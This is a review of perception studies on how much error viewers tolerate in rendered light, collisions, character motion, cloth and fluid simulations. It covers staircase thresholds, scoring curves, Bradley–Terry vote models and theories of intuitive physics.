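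Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that we judge the direction of light locally but don't check that the local judgments agree. Painters have benefited from this for centuries. Cavanagh (2005) points to *The Birth of the Virgin*, which Fra Carnevale painted in the 1460s with careful perspective but inconsistent shadows that don't bother viewers. The people in the foreground cast deep shadows, those on the plaza behind them cast none, and the shadows on one wall rise.

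Hany Farid and Mary Bravo, who work on detecting faked photographs, reported in 2010 that people are also poor at spotting errors in the geometry of shadows, reflections and perspective. Anyone can check for some of these errors with a ruler, but viewers don't seem to do anything similar by eye. If a scene has a single small light, a line from each point of a shadow through the part of the object that cast it should lead back to the light, so all such lines in a photograph must meet at one point.

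In the cube displays, people quickly noticed differences in the colour or intensity of the light. Errors in its direction were easy to miss, except on faces. In another preliminary test, people spotted a wrongly lit face in about 300 milliseconds, but took nearly twice as long when it was upside down, which suggests that familiarity helps. All of these pictures were still, and Ostrovsky and colleagues left open whether motion makes the errors easier to see.

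Renderers can also save work by allowing differences that people see but don't care about. In *Visual equivalence*, Ramanarayanan, Ferwerda and colleagues call two images visually equivalent if they give the same impression of a scene even though they visibly differ. They blurred or warped illumination maps, which record the light arriving at an object from every direction, and tested how the changes affected the apparent shape, material and lighting of objects. The effect depended on the object. For example, a warped window might stand out in the clear reflection on a smooth chrome ball, but less so on crumpled foil, which breaks up the reflection anyway. They used the results to build predictors of when an image that needed less computation would be equivalent, checked the predictors in a further study, and used them to speed up two rendering methods.

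A simple comparison of pixels can't distinguish errors that viewers notice from errors they don't. *Quantifying image quality in graphics* gives the example of an object that has shifted by a few pixels. An observer is unlikely to notice the shift, but a program that subtracts one image from the other will find errors all along the object's edges.

### Accurate light as a working tool

Debattista and colleagues compared three levels of accuracy directly. They drove 24 people round a real test track as passengers, then put them in a moving simulator with a headset that showed the same drive. Another 21 people used only the simulator. One person dropped out with motion sickness, leaving 44. Everyone rated three versions from 1 to 100 for closeness to the real world:

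| Version | What the renderer computed |
|---|---|
| Low | Light from the sun and a constant background level, with no shadows or reflections in the windscreen |
| Medium | The same, with shadows and with reflections and refraction in glass |
| High | Full path tracing, including light that bounces around inside the car |

For the overall experience, people could tell the low version from the other two but did not rate the medium and high versions significantly differently. This suggests that shadows and reflections bring most of the benefit and that the last and slowest step adds little for a passenger, though a study of 44 people could have missed a small difference between the medium and high versions.

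A studio can still have good reasons to take that last step in accuracy. Viewers see only the finished shot, but a lighting artist may have to move the sun, change the car's paint and have a new version ready the next morning. If the light is simulated accurately, the glow on the dashboard changes to match, whereas someone has to notice and correct a faked glow. Better physics may also prevent the errors of colour and intensity that viewers do notice, so predictable editing is probably not the only reason to use it.

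A convincing picture may not be enough for car designers. Debattista and colleagues give the example of a screen in bright sunshine. If the renderer gets the glare wrong, a screen that is readable in the simulator may be unreadable in the real car.

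## How much error viewers accept in collisions

People in the driving-simulator study rated whole scenes, so their scores don't show how large any single error could get before viewers objected. Researchers have measured this for collisions by changing one thing at a time, such as the direction a ball takes after an impact. The viewer-based curves that O'Sullivan and colleagues proposed in place of Chenney and Forsyth's 10° come from the most detailed of these measurements.

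### The staircase method

O'Sullivan's team measured acceptance thresholds with the staircase method, a standard technique in perception research. An observer watches a collision, then presses one mouse button if it looked natural and another if it looked distorted. The program increases the distortion after each "natural" response and reduces it after each "distorted" one.

Suppose an observer accepts direction errors up to about 45°. The program starts with a correct collision and adds 20° of error at a time. The observer accepts 0°, 20° and 40° but rejects 60°. The program then switches to steps of 10°, and the observer alternately rejects 50° and accepts 40°. Each change of answer counts as a reversal. The program stops after eight reversals and averages the values at the last four, which here gives 45°.

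Another staircase starts with an obvious error and gradually reduces it. If the observer answers consistently, both staircases should end near the same value, and in these experiments the starting point made no significant difference. The program randomly mixed trials from up to 16 staircases so observers could not predict the next trial.

The method is efficient because most trials fall close to the threshold. But the result depends on observers' standards as well as what they can see, so a strict observer and a lenient one may notice the same oddity and respond differently.

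### Two balls in outer space

The display showed two grey spheres, 4 centimetres across, on a black background with a white grid. One was at rest, and the other came in horizontally from the right at 6 or 12 centimetres a second and hit it off centre. The researchers told observers to imagine the balls in outer space, with equal masses and no gravity or friction. Under those conditions, the balls move apart at right angles after an off-centre hit if they lose no energy.

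Fourteen colleagues and students from the first author's institution and a nine-year-old girl took part in the first block of experiments. The second block had 14 observers, half of them from the first block, and the third had 14 paid undergraduates. The groups were small and mostly young men.

The design came from Kaiser and Proffitt's *Observers' sensitivity to dynamic anomalies in collisions* (1987), which had concluded that people judge collisions competently both with and without friction. Kaiser and Proffitt used flat discs a centimetre across. O'Sullivan's observers, who saw larger, three-dimensional balls on a bigger screen, accepted errors in direction almost twice as large. The thresholds therefore depend partly on the display and are not constants of human vision.

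### Errors of direction

The program changed the balls' paths in four ways. It rotated both paths together, changed only the struck ball's path, changed only the striking ball's path, or widened or narrowed the angle between them.

Observers tolerated far larger errors in the striking ball's path than in the struck ball's. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that people watch the struck ball and treat the striking ball as a distraction, but they did not track eye movements and call this explanation an assumption. Observers also accepted more error when the angle between the separating balls was too wide than when it was too narrow.

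*Fool Me Twice* (Yeh, Reinman and colleagues, 2009) lists large thresholds of about 60° in the more acceptable direction and 50° in the other. With a 60° error, a ball that should have left towards twelve on a clock face could leave towards two, and an observer would still call the collision natural about half of the time.

The experiment also corrected Kaiser and Proffitt's explanation of why their observers accepted larger errors when the paths turned downwards than when they turned upwards. They had attributed this to an expectation of gravity, although they had told observers to ignore gravity. In their displays, however, the moving disc always hit the other from above, which sends the struck disc downwards. A downward error therefore matched the direction of gravity and also turned the struck disc's path further from the first disc's line of approach.

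To separate the two explanations, O'Sullivan's team also had the ball hit from below. If observers were expecting gravity, they would still have preferred downward errors, but they now preferred upward ones. When the researchers turned the view so that the ball was hit from the front or the back, observers showed the same preference for errors away from or towards the viewer, although one of those two results fell just short of statistical significance. Regardless of gravity, people seem to accept a struck ball that veers too far from its original line of travel more readily than one that stays too close to it.

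The shape of the collision probably matters too. In an off-centre hit, the correct direction depends on exactly where the balls touch, which is hard to see. In a head-on hit, the struck ball should continue in the first ball's direction. In *Predictive visual uncertainty around moving trajectories influences causality judgments in launching displays*, Eicke-Kanani, Tatai and colleagues (2026) showed 35 people head-on collisions in which the struck disc left up to 60° off course. The further it strayed, the weaker people's impression that one disc had made the other move. In the practice session, the researchers used the 60° error as their example of a highly implausible collision. Their observers rated the causal connection, not how natural the motion looked, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, applying a 60° tolerance to a head-on collision would be risky.

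Eicke-Kanani's team also found that causal ratings were higher, on average, when the discs moved diagonally than when they moved horizontally or vertically. People are generally less precise about diagonal directions, which fits the idea that viewers accept more error when they are less sure what should happen.

### Errors of speed and spin

Observers accepted balls that left too fast more readily than balls that left too slowly, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Yeh lists the limits as 50 per cent too fast and 40 per cent too slow. Because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, a ball has 2.25 times the correct energy at the upper limit and 0.36 times at the lower, errors that would make either result useless to an engineer.

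To test spin, the researchers replaced the stationary ball with a block, an L-shape, a T-shape or a plus sign that turned when the moving ball hit it. The preference for too much over too little was much clearer here. Observers also tolerated errors in spin more than errors in speed, and they complained more about this task than about any other.

O'Sullivan's team give a good reason for the difficulty of judging spin. No choice of masses could explain the distorted paths of two balls after a collision, but an L-shape that spins too fast might be made of a lighter material. The researchers had told observers that every object had the same density, and observers had to remember this while watching. Without that instruction, many of the "wrong" spins would have been physically plausible.

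Two of the same researchers, O'Sullivan and Dingliana, had earlier simulated colliding L-shapes at several levels of accuracy in *Collisions and Perception*. At the crudest level, the solver treated each L as a sphere, so the collision gave it almost no spin, which looked obviously wrong. They then added a random spin, within limits taken from accurate collisions, and this largely hid the poor physics. Almost all of the 20 participants said the collisions with a lot of spin were the most realistic. When the objects moved fast, participants even rated the more accurate collisions below some of the cruder ones.

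### Bouncing too early or too late

Games often test for collisions with simplified shapes, such as clusters of spheres that roughly fill an object. If the spheres stick out beyond the real surface, two objects can bounce off each other before they touch. Using more and smaller spheres narrows the gap but takes longer to compute, and the scene may pause when many objects collide at once.

Kaiser and Proffitt's observers had shown no tolerance for objects that moved off before contact. O'Sullivan's observers accepted small gaps, which Yeh lists as one millimetre for those 4-centimetre balls, and much larger gaps when the camera angle hid them.

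In the earlier work, O'Sullivan and Dingliana found that people missed more gaps when a collision happened further from the point they were looking at. Other moving objects could also distract people from a gap, but only if they looked similar to the colliding ones. When people watched for a gap between two white discs, extra white discs made it harder to spot, but up to nine bright red circles had no significant effect. A typical game explosion, with hundreds of similar bricks, should therefore hide gaps very well.

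A late bounce is easier to notice. Observers in a 2003 study accepted an average pause of 60 milliseconds between contact and response, which is about one and a half frames of film, or between three and four frames of a game running at 60 frames a second. In earlier tests, participants rated pauses of 100 and 300 milliseconds as less believable than none, and complained that the balls seemed to "stick together".

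Fourteen of 15 observers tolerated a longer pause when the ball was moving slowly, but O'Sullivan's team reported that the effect was not statistically significant. If speed made no difference, a split this uneven would occur in only about one in a thousand experiments. The effect is probably real, and their test was probably too weak to detect it.

More recent work also suggests that 60 milliseconds is not a fixed limit. In *Phenomenal Causality and Sensory Realism*, Meding, Bruijns and colleagues (2020) showed nine people collisions with pauses of up to 400 milliseconds. The impression that one object had moved the other faded gradually as the pause grew. It was also slightly weaker for photorealistic billiard balls than for plain discs when the balls moved like the discs, with the first ball stopping dead. It was much stronger when the photorealistic balls also rebounded and slid like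 real ones. With the simpler motion and no pause, the impression was only as strong as it was with realistic motion and a pause of 100 milliseconds. A film-maker who improves the picture without improving the motion may therefore make the motion look worse.

The Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte started this line of research in the 1940s, often with only himself and two colleagues as observers. *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality* (White, 2025) repeated 14 of his experiments with a hundred students and found different results for delays.

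### Turning a threshold into a score

To score errors of other sizes, O’Sullivan and colleagues used the bell curve described earlier, which equals one half at the acceptance threshold T. With their standard deviation of T/√(ln 4), the score for an error of size x is exp(−ln 2 × (x/T)²), or more simply

p(x) = 2^(−(x/T)²)

A correct collision scores 1, and an error of twice the threshold scores 1/16. Because people accept more error in some directions than in others, each kind of error needs two curves, one for each side. Here are the scores for the direction thresholds in Yeh's list:

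| Error of direction | Score where T = 60° | Score where T = 50° |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 30° | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 90° | 0.21 | 0.11 |

By the same formula, a bounce that comes one film frame (42 milliseconds) late scores 0.71, and one that comes two frames late scores 0.26.

The experiments support the middle of the curve better than its ends. Most of the staircase trials were near the threshold, so they provide little evidence of how quickly acceptance falls beyond it. The formula also gives every correct collision a score of 1, but people sometimes find correct collisions unconvincing, as they did with the fast L-shapes.

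For scenes with several objects, the researchers also made an assumption about attention. They gave each object one score for when the viewer is watching it and another for when the viewer is looking elsewhere, then averaged the two, weighted by likelihood. Suppose an error scores 0.5 on a watched ball and 0.8 on an unwatched one. With two moving balls, if it is unknown which one the viewer is watching, the error scores 0.65. With ten objects, the viewer watches each a tenth of the time, and the same error scores 0.77.

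They then used the curves to compare levels of accuracy in a game. They collided 100 pairs of objects at each of several levels, from one crude set of spheres up to the exact shapes. As accuracy rose, the scores for direction, speed and gaps generally improved and the score for delay fell. A developer could use such a comparison to decide how much accuracy is worth waiting for. But the team had no data on how the errors combine, so they left developers to weigh a wrong bounce against a late one.

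### Random errors in a crowded scene

Game developers need results for larger scenes. Yeh and colleagues built one with a brick building, ten human figures, two cars that crash into the walls at about 100 miles an hour, and a cannon that fires a ball every 0.04 seconds. They simulated it with the Open Dynamics Engine, a free physics engine, and deliberately introduced errors into its arithmetic.

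They sorted the resulting errors into three classes. Imperceptible errors are too small for an average person to see. Bounded errors are visible but stay within limits, as when a brick lands in the wrong place. Catastrophic errors keep growing until the simulation explodes.

Every time the engine added, subtracted or multiplied two numbers, the program changed the answer by a random percentage, up to a set limit. The team raised this limit in tenfold steps from 0.0001 to 100 per cent, and ran each version 100 times. They also tested the main stages of the engine separately.

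The effects of the added errors were hard to measure because, in a chaotic scene, a tiny error can send a brick to the other side of the yard. After that, comparing its speed with that of the same brick in an error-free run makes little sense. So the team ran a third version alongside the faulty and error-free ones. At every step, it copied the positions and contacts from the faulty run, then computed the next movement without added errors. The difference between that movement and the faulty run's showed how much error each step had introduced by itself.

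They plotted the worst errors in energy, speed, direction, overlap and other quantities. Most of the curves stayed flat at first and then rose steeply as the simulation became unstable. They took the last value before that rise as the limit.

| Stage of the engine | What it does | Largest error tolerated in each operation |
|---|---|---|
| Broad phase | Rules out pairs of objects that are too far apart to collide | 1% |
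| Narrow phase | Finds the points where the remaining pairs touch | 1% |
| Island processing | Sets up the equations for each group of connected objects and later moves the objects | 0.01% |
| Constraint solver | Finds the forces that satisfy those equations | 1% |
| All stages together | | 0.1% |

Island processing is the most sensitive stage because a mistake there can move an object that nothing has pushed. The constraint solver goes over its equations repeatedly, so later passes can correct earlier mistakes.

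Oddly, the engine tolerated ten times more error when every stage was faulty than when only island processing was. Yeh's team attribute this to random errors averaging closer to zero as their number grows. That explanation is not very convincing, because unrelated errors in other stages would normally add to the total variation. The difference may instead come from rough limits, since the team tested only powers of ten and picked the turning points from graphs.

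### Why the two-ball thresholds did not carry over

With an error of 0.1 per cent in every operation, a simple collision between two balls stayed well inside the 2003 thresholds. The direction, for example, was wrong by about 0.3°. In the crowded scene, the same setting produced direction errors of up to 151° and speed changes of up to 15 times.

A harmless change to the solver was enough to exceed most of the thresholds. The solver corrects constraints one at a time, and each correction disturbs the earlier ones, so the result depends on the order. Suppose three beads on a line should sit 10 centimetres apart but are at 0, 10 and 30. A simple solver that corrects the first pair and then the second leaves them at 0, 15 and 25. Starting with the second pair leaves them at 2.5, 12.5 and 25. More passes would bring the two results together, but a game has to stop early. In a pile of bricks,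 even a small difference can change which brick falls.

Neither order is more correct. In the Open Dynamics Engine, the order normally depends on which objects the program created first, and some engines shuffle it to avoid favouring particular constraints. When Yeh and colleagues changed only the order, the direction of some objects changed by up to 99° and their speed by a factor of up to five. They watched the result frame by frame and judged the differences invisible or very brief. Those differences exceeded the 2003 thresholds, so applying the thresholds would have meant rejecting an ordinary simulation.

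Part of the problem is that the thresholds were compared with the single worst error in the whole scene. Most of these errors affected bricks that were barely moving. If a brick that should move at 0.1 millimetres a second moves at 1.5 for one frame, its speed is wrong by a factor of 15, but nobody can see it. O'Sullivan's observers, by contrast, were watching a single large collision and had nothing else to look at.

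The gap threshold also has a problem of scale. Observers accepted a one-millimetre gap on the screen between balls 4 centimetres wide. Yeh's team applied the same one-millimetre threshold to distances in the simulated world, where even the run without added errors had one-centimetre gaps. If a scene 10 metres wide fills a 40-centimetre screen, a centimetre in the scene is only 0.4 millimetres on the screen, which is within the original threshold.

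O'Sullivan and colleagues had warned that their curves were valid only for the simple events they had tested. A crowded scene needs its own thresholds, and the 2009 limits don't fully supply them, because they mark where the simulation becomes unstable rather than where viewers notice something wrong. To check that the two roughly coincide, members of Yeh's team watched the runs, a test they called "highly subjective". Above their limits they saw bricks moving on their own and human figures flying apart, and below them they saw no clear faults.

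The acceptable error also varies from scene to scene. *The Art of Deception*, by Yeh, Faloutsos and colleagues, tested eight scenes with less precise arithmetic. In some, the constraint solver still gave acceptable results when rounding could change a number by up to about 6 per cent. In another, rounding errors had to stay below about 0.006 per cent.

In both papers the researchers used total energy as a proxy for whether a scene looked believable. In 2009 they called it a reliable predictor but suggested that studies with human subjects could test this further. *The Art of Deception* makes the stronger claim that roughly conserving energy "guarantees believability". It proposes switching back to full precision whenever the energy changes by more than 10 per cent between steps, not counting energy the player adds.

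That rule should catch explosions, but the two-ball experiments suggest that it is a poor measure of what people notice. About half the time, observers accepted collisions that more than doubled the balls' energy. A ball that leaves at the correct speed but in the opposite direction has exactly the right energy, but it scores about 0.002 on the 2003 curve.

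## How viewers judge moving bodies, cloth and liquids

Researchers have also measured how much error viewers accept in familiar sights, such as people jumping, clothes swinging and water splashing. The size of an error only partly determines whether viewers accept it. The same wrong speed can look fine when a person throws a ball but wrong when the ball comes off a ramp.

### Jumping and running figures

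Once a jumper's feet leave the ground, the take-off and gravity determine the path of the body's centre of mass. Its horizontal speed stays nearly constant, and its vertical speed changes at a steady rate. Game developers often break these rules when they stretch or join motion-capture recordings of real performers.

Reitsma and Pollard (2003), in *Perceptual Metrics for Character Animation*, added errors to human jumps and tested whether people could detect them. People detected errors in horizontal speed more easily than errors in vertical speed, and added acceleration more easily than added deceleration. A game that has to make a recorded jump cover 10 per cent more distance can raise the horizontal speed by 10 per cent, or raise the vertical take-off speed by 10 per cent to keep the character in the air for 10 per cent longer. On these results, players should be less likely to notice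 the change in vertical speed.

In *Effect of Character Animacy and Preparatory Motion on Perceptual Magnitude of Errors*, Reitsma, Andrews and Pollard (2008) put the same flights on three kinds of character. Viewers responded to the type and size of the errors in much the same way on all three, but they were more sensitive to some errors on the more human-like characters. Seeing the movement before take-off also seemed to matter, but the researchers found no evidence that this was because viewers noticed when the push-off didn't match the flight.

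How a body is drawn also affects what viewers see in its movement, even though people can recognise a friend's walk from a few dots of light on the joints. Hodgins, O'Brien and Tumblin (1998) tested this with a simulated runner in *Perception of human motion with different geometric models*. Students watched 40 pairs of four-second clips, half with a stick figure and half with a solid body built from polygons, and said whether the two runs in each pair were the same. In the first test, with 26 students, some runs had an exaggerated twist of the torso. In the second, with 24, the arms swung too far, and in the third, with another 26, the upper body wobbled by up to about 9 degrees at each joint.

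A student who answers "different" to everything would catch every change, so Hodgins and colleagues used a score that corrects for this habit:

sensitivity = ½ [ln(H/(1 − H)) − ln(F/(1 − F))]

Here H is the fraction of changed pairs that the student called different, and F is the same fraction for identical pairs. Guessing gives a score of zero. The average score was higher with the solid body than with the stick figure, by 0.43 in the torso test, 0.41 in the arm test and 0.74 in the wobble test. A student with no bias towards either answer who got 60 per cent right with the stick figure would get about 70 per cent right with the solid body in the first two tests and 76 per cent in the third.

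Several students were certain they had done better with the stick figure when they had done worse. Hodgins and colleagues, who knew the runs well, answered nearly every question correctly when they took the tests themselves. They advise animators not to test a movement only on a stick figure, since an audience may notice more in the finished character. But they caution that a stick figure might show some other kind of change better.

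### Throws by a person and by a ramp

Sports games have to adapt one recorded throw to many distances. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Motion Editing for Realistic Throwing Animations*, Vicovaro, Hoyet and colleagues recorded a man throwing a tennis ball five metres, both overarm and underarm. They applied the movement to a realistic character and changed the ball's speed at release without changing the thrower's motion. In a later experiment, they replaced the thrower with a wooden ramp that launched the ball from the same place at the same speed and angle. Each of the four experiments had 15 participants and used the staircase method to find how much change viewers would accept.

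| What launched the ball | Accepted loss of speed | Accepted gain in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Person, overarm | 26% | 48% |
| Person, underarm | 14% | 48% |
| Ramp matching the overarm throw | 35% | 25% |
| Ramp matching the underarm throw | 39% | 14% |

Viewers accepted a ball that was too fast much more readily than one that was too slow when a person threw it, but the reverse was true with the ramp. At the 48 per cent limit, the underarm ball flew more than twice as far as the real one.

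In another experiment, Vicovaro and colleagues also sped up or slowed down the thrower's arm to match the ball. The thresholds did not change significantly, even though this removed the physical mismatch. The researchers suspect that people in both experiments judged mainly by distance, accepting any throw that landed within the range they expected from that style of throwing. People usually lob a ball high when throwing it underarm to someone nearby. When the researchers raised the release angle of the underarm throw by 23 degrees, viewers accepted it half of the time even though the ball travelled only about half as far. Slowing the ball shortened the throw by only 24 per cent at the same level of acceptance.

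Viewers have no bodily experience of launching a ball the way a ramp does. Vicovaro and colleagues suggest that they may overestimate gravity in mechanical launches, which would make a ball that drops early look right. The animations also ignored friction, so the ball slid along the ramp. A real tennis ball would roll and, because it is hollow, put about two-fifths of its kinetic energy into spinning, so it would leave the ramp about 23 per cent slower. Viewers may therefore have accepted slow balls partly because the slower speeds were physically realistic, although the experiment did not test this.

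These thresholds probably apply only to light objects, and viewers may tolerate less error when a game character throws a boulder. Earlier researchers found that people could accurately estimate how far someone had thrown an unseen 2.5-kilogram sandbag from the thrower's movements alone. A tennis ball weighs about 60 grams, and much of its speed comes from the wrist and fingers, which viewers of the animation could barely see.

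Viewers' tolerance can also change during a ball's flight. Nothing pushes the ball forward after it leaves the hand, but viewers are fairly insensitive to extra acceleration early in the flight. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that observers tended to tolerate anomalies less as the ball got further from the thrower. They suggest that people project their own intentions onto the ball, or even feel they still have some power over it while it is close.

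### How fabric looks and how it moves

Simulating how cloth moves and rendering its surface both take a lot of computing, so it helps studios to know which matters more when people identify a fabric. Aliaga, O'Sullivan and colleagues tested this in *Sackcloth or Silk?*. They filmed one-metre squares of seven fabrics, from stiff burlap to sheer silk, draped over a spinning stool. They then simulated each one, adjusting its movement by hand until it resembled the film, and combined every surface with every kind of movement to make 49 videos, including one of burlap that swung like silk.

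Sixty-three people took two tests. In the first, they matched each simulated cloth to one of the seven real films. Both the surface and the movement influenced their answers, but the surface had much more influence for burlap, polyester satin and silk. People confused the other fabrics more often. In the second test, they saw a real film beside two simulations, one correct and one with either the wrong surface or the wrong movement, and picked the closer match. For most fabrics, they detected a wrong surface more easily than a wrong movement.

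Silk was the exception because its movement is so distinctive. People often called a cloth silk if it moved like silk, even when it had the surface of burlap. This fits Pixar's experience on *Incredibles 2*, where silky pyjamas looked wrong when they moved stiffly.

Camera distance did not affect the results of either test. Aliaga and colleagues point out that a supervisor who approves a cloth simulation before seeing it with its final surface may misjudge how the finished shot will look. But their participants had to recognise fabrics, not judge whether the movement was natural, and a viewer can recognise a jacket as denim and still think it moves oddly. The researchers also tested only cloth on a stool, and they say clothes on characters need a separate study.

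### From votes to scores

Liquids are harder to test one error at a time, because changing the solver alters the whole splash. Um, Hu and Thuerey (2017) therefore compared entire simulations in *Perceptual Evaluation of Liquid Simulation Methods*. They collected 48,800 votes from 557 people in 65 countries, recruited through crowd-sourcing websites.

Um and colleagues used two experiments that engineers had already filmed with real water. In one, a column of water collapses in a tank about three metres long and hits an obstacle. In the other, a narrow tank rocks back and forth until waves form. Participants watched the film of real water beside two simulations and chose the closer one. Each person judged every pair twice, in random order, and the researchers rejected anyone whose two answers matched for less than 70 per cent of the pairs. A study of seven videos has 21 pairs, so each person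 voted 42 times.

To turn the votes into scores, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each video i has a score sᵢ, and the probability that a person chooses video i over video j is

p = e^(sᵢ − sⱼ) / (1 + e^(sᵢ − sⱼ))

Two videos with equal scores each win half the time. A program looks for the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

Suppose 100 people compare videos A and B, and 75 choose A. Call the difference between their scores d. Leaving out a constant, the logarithm of the probability of these votes is

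75d − 100 ln(1 + e^d)

This is largest where its slope, 75 − 100p, is zero, so p = 0.75. The odds are then 3 to 1, so e^d = 3 and d = ln 3, or about 1.10. The program could give A a score of 1.10 and B a score of 0, or 11.10 and 10, because only the difference affects the probabilities. The scores therefore show only how often A beats B, not whether A looks good. For the same reason, scores from different studies can't be compared.

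With more than two videos, the model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If a third video, C, beats A by 60 votes to 40, its odds against A are 1.5 to 1. The model multiplies these by A's odds of 3 to 1 against B, and predicts that C will beat B by 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent of the time. But people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because they look at something different in each pair. No set of scores can represent these preferences. Developers of AI systems often use the same model to train reward models on people's choices between two outputs.

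### Which simulated water won

Um and colleagues tested seven solvers. Some used smoothed particle hydrodynamics (SPH), which represents water as particles and computes the pressure on each from its neighbours. Others computed the pressure on a grid. The best known of these is FLIP, which film studios use widely. It also uses particles to move the water.

When all the solvers had about the same number of particles, two versions of SPH scored highest. But SPH takes longer to compute each particle, so a studio with a deadline will care more about how the solvers compare when given the same computing time. When Um and colleagues gave the four best solvers about the same computing time, FLIP and a close relative called APIC scored highest. They could use 5.3 million particles, while the two SPH solvers could use only 143,000 and 84,000.

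Splashes seem to have influenced many of the votes. Solvers that produced few droplets tended to score poorly. When the researchers gave FLIP a neural network that creates extra splashes, its score for the collapsing column rose from 2.28 to 4.18. By the formula above, viewers should choose the version with more splashes 87 per cent of the time. For the rocking tank, the score rose from 1.83 to 2.66, so viewers should choose that version 70 per cent of the time.

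Um and colleagues use "visual accuracy" scores to measure how closely viewers think simulated water resembles real water, which is not the same as physical accuracy. Engineers had measured the flow in both tanks, but the scores are based only on viewers' votes. Viewers might well rate a solver highly for producing the right amount of spray even if the wave beneath it arrived late.

### Judging without a reference

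Viewers' judgements were much more consistent across rendering styles when they could compare the simulations with film of real water. Um and colleagues rendered six simulations of the collapsing column, once with an opaque surface like matt plastic and once with a transparent one that bent and reflected light. With the reference film, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. When the researchers removed the film and asked people which simulation they preferred, the correlation dropped to −0.01, so a simulation's score with one surface did not predict its score with the other.

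Six videos are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. If six items show a correlation of zero, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. Without the film, viewers were also asked which video they preferred instead of which was closer to real water, so the missing film may not account for the whole effect. Some judgments stayed consistent without it. Scores for glossy and for cloudy water still agreed closely with those for the opaque surface, and only scores for clear water, which has complicated reflections, did not.

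A reference doesn't have to show exactly the same event, but viewers apparently need to see water doing something roughly similar. When Um and colleagues replaced the film of the collapsing column with one of waves at a seashore, the scores hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93. When they used the film of the rocking tank instead, the agreement with the original scores was no longer statistically significant.

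Researchers have since used references to build automatic measures of quality. In *Quality assessment of 3D human animation*, Rekik, Wuhrer and colleagues (2025) took detailed three-dimensional recordings of people walking and hopping and added faults that animation software often produces: feet that slid or floated above the ground, jerky movements, twisted joints, and limbs that passed through each other. Twenty-four people rated each of the 250 damaged versions against its original. A simple weighted sum of measurements of the body's shape and movement predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.9, better than a neural network the team used for comparison. Such a formula could replace many of a studio's viewer tests, but it was fitted to ratings of walking and hopping figures with faults that the researchers had chosen.

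### Hidden forces in a glass of cola

Um and colleagues tested water without art direction. For his master's thesis, *Perceived Realism in Art Directed Fluid Animation*, Møller (2017) asked 114 people about three animations of ice cubes falling into a glass of cola. In the first, the liquid responded only to the ice, gravity and air drag. In the second, an invisible force pushed most of the splash up into a crown shape, and the software added liquid to fill any holes. In the third, some of the cola also spiralled into the air and formed a floating heart.

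People rated each animation from 1 to 7:

| Animation | Looks realistic | Moves in a physically correct way |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary splash | 4.52 | 4.57 |
| Crown made by a hidden force | 4.27 | 3.92 |
| Crown and floating heart | 3.71 | 2.58 |

(Møller labels these figures medians, but the median of 114 whole-number ratings can only be a whole or half number, so they are probably averages.)

People did not rate the crown as significantly less realistic than the ordinary splash, but they did rate its movement as less correct. An effects artist could see the first result as a reason to use the force and the second as a reason to be careful with it. When people had to pick the most realistic of the three, 62 per cent chose the ordinary splash and 24 per cent the crown. Many of them could therefore tell the difference once they had seen both, although a cinema audience sees only one version.

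The ratings by viewing order support the same conclusion. People who saw the floating heart first rated its movement 3.18 on average, while those who had already seen at least one of the other animations rated it 2.28. Viewers seem to have used the earlier animations as a reference, even though those were also simulations.

The thesis covers a single scene, and Møller did not try to find the threshold for each force. Participants watched unsupervised on their own phones and computers. Even the ordinary splash scored well below 7, partly because the spilled cola did not make the table look wet enough. Viewers may therefore have been reacting to the table's dry appearance rather than to the force they were meant to judge.

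### One kind of information at a time

In *Understanding natural dynamics*, Proffitt and Gilden (1989) proposed a general explanation for why people judge some motions well and others badly. They argued that people can make good use of only one salient kind of information about an event, so they do well when that is enough to judge it and usually fail when they have to combine several kinds.

Viewers need only one kind of information to judge a falling stone, the path of its centre of mass. Proffitt and Kaiser (1991), in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays*, give a similar example with a pendulum whose string breaks at the top of its swing. The weight is motionless at that instant, so it drops straight down. Many people draw a curve when asked what happens next, but people who see both versions animated recognise the straight drop as the natural one. *Influence of animation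 on dynamical judgments* (1992) concludes that animation helps in this way only when a single kind of information matters.

Rotation is more complicated to judge because it depends on how an object's mass is spread out. When a spinning skater stretches out her arms, she slows down, and if her resistance to turning doubles, her rate of spin halves. Proffitt and Kaiser describe an experiment with an animated satellite that opened its solar panels while spinning, which should slow it in the same way. Viewers rejected the animation when the satellite stopped dead or reversed. They accepted the other versions equally, including those in which it kept the same speed or spun faster.

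Expertise hardly helps people judge how objects roll. A hoop takes about 15 per cent longer than a solid disc to roll down a slope, whatever the mass or radius of either, but most people think the way mass is distributed makes no difference. Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan (1990), in *Understanding wheel dynamics*, found that racing cyclists and high-school physics teachers had much the same intuitive misunderstandings as undergraduates, although the teachers could work out the answers with pen and paper.

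People seem to judge collisions by switching between simple rules. Gilden and Proffitt (1989), in *Understanding collision dynamics*, asked people which of two colliding objects was heavier. People assumed either that the object that bounced backwards was lighter or that the faster one was. Each rule is often right, but when the two disagreed, people did no better than chance and never combined the rules.

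This theory explains several results from animation. Viewers of colliding shapes tolerated errors in spin more than errors in speed, and other researchers found that people missed even large changes in a character's angular momentum during acrobatic jumps. An animator who has to cheat should probably cheat on rotation. The theory may also explain why splashes had such a strong influence on the votes on water, if viewers were using spray as their one salient cue. It does not explain the throwing results, because a ball follows the same path through the air whether it leaves a ramp or a hand. An explanation of those results must also include what viewers expect from each kind of launch.

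### A game engine in the head

In 2017, Tomer Ullman and colleagues gave a different account, comparing intuitive physics to a game engine. They proposed that the mind predicts what will happen in a scene by running a quick, approximate simulation, with shortcuts like those used in games. This would explain why people recognise the pendulum's correct fall when they see it. It also fits the higher ratings that Eicke-Kanani's observers gave to diagonal collisions, since a simulation that starts from uncertain measurements should allow a wider range of outcomes.

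The satellite is a problem for this account because even a simple engine that tracked spin would not speed up a satellite as it opened its panels. Gilden (1991) raised a broader objection in *On the Origins of Dynamical Awareness*, long before the game-engine proposal. He argued that people's impressions of physical quantities such as mass generally follow simple features of the visible movement, such as the ratio of two speeds, rather than the values in the equations of motion.

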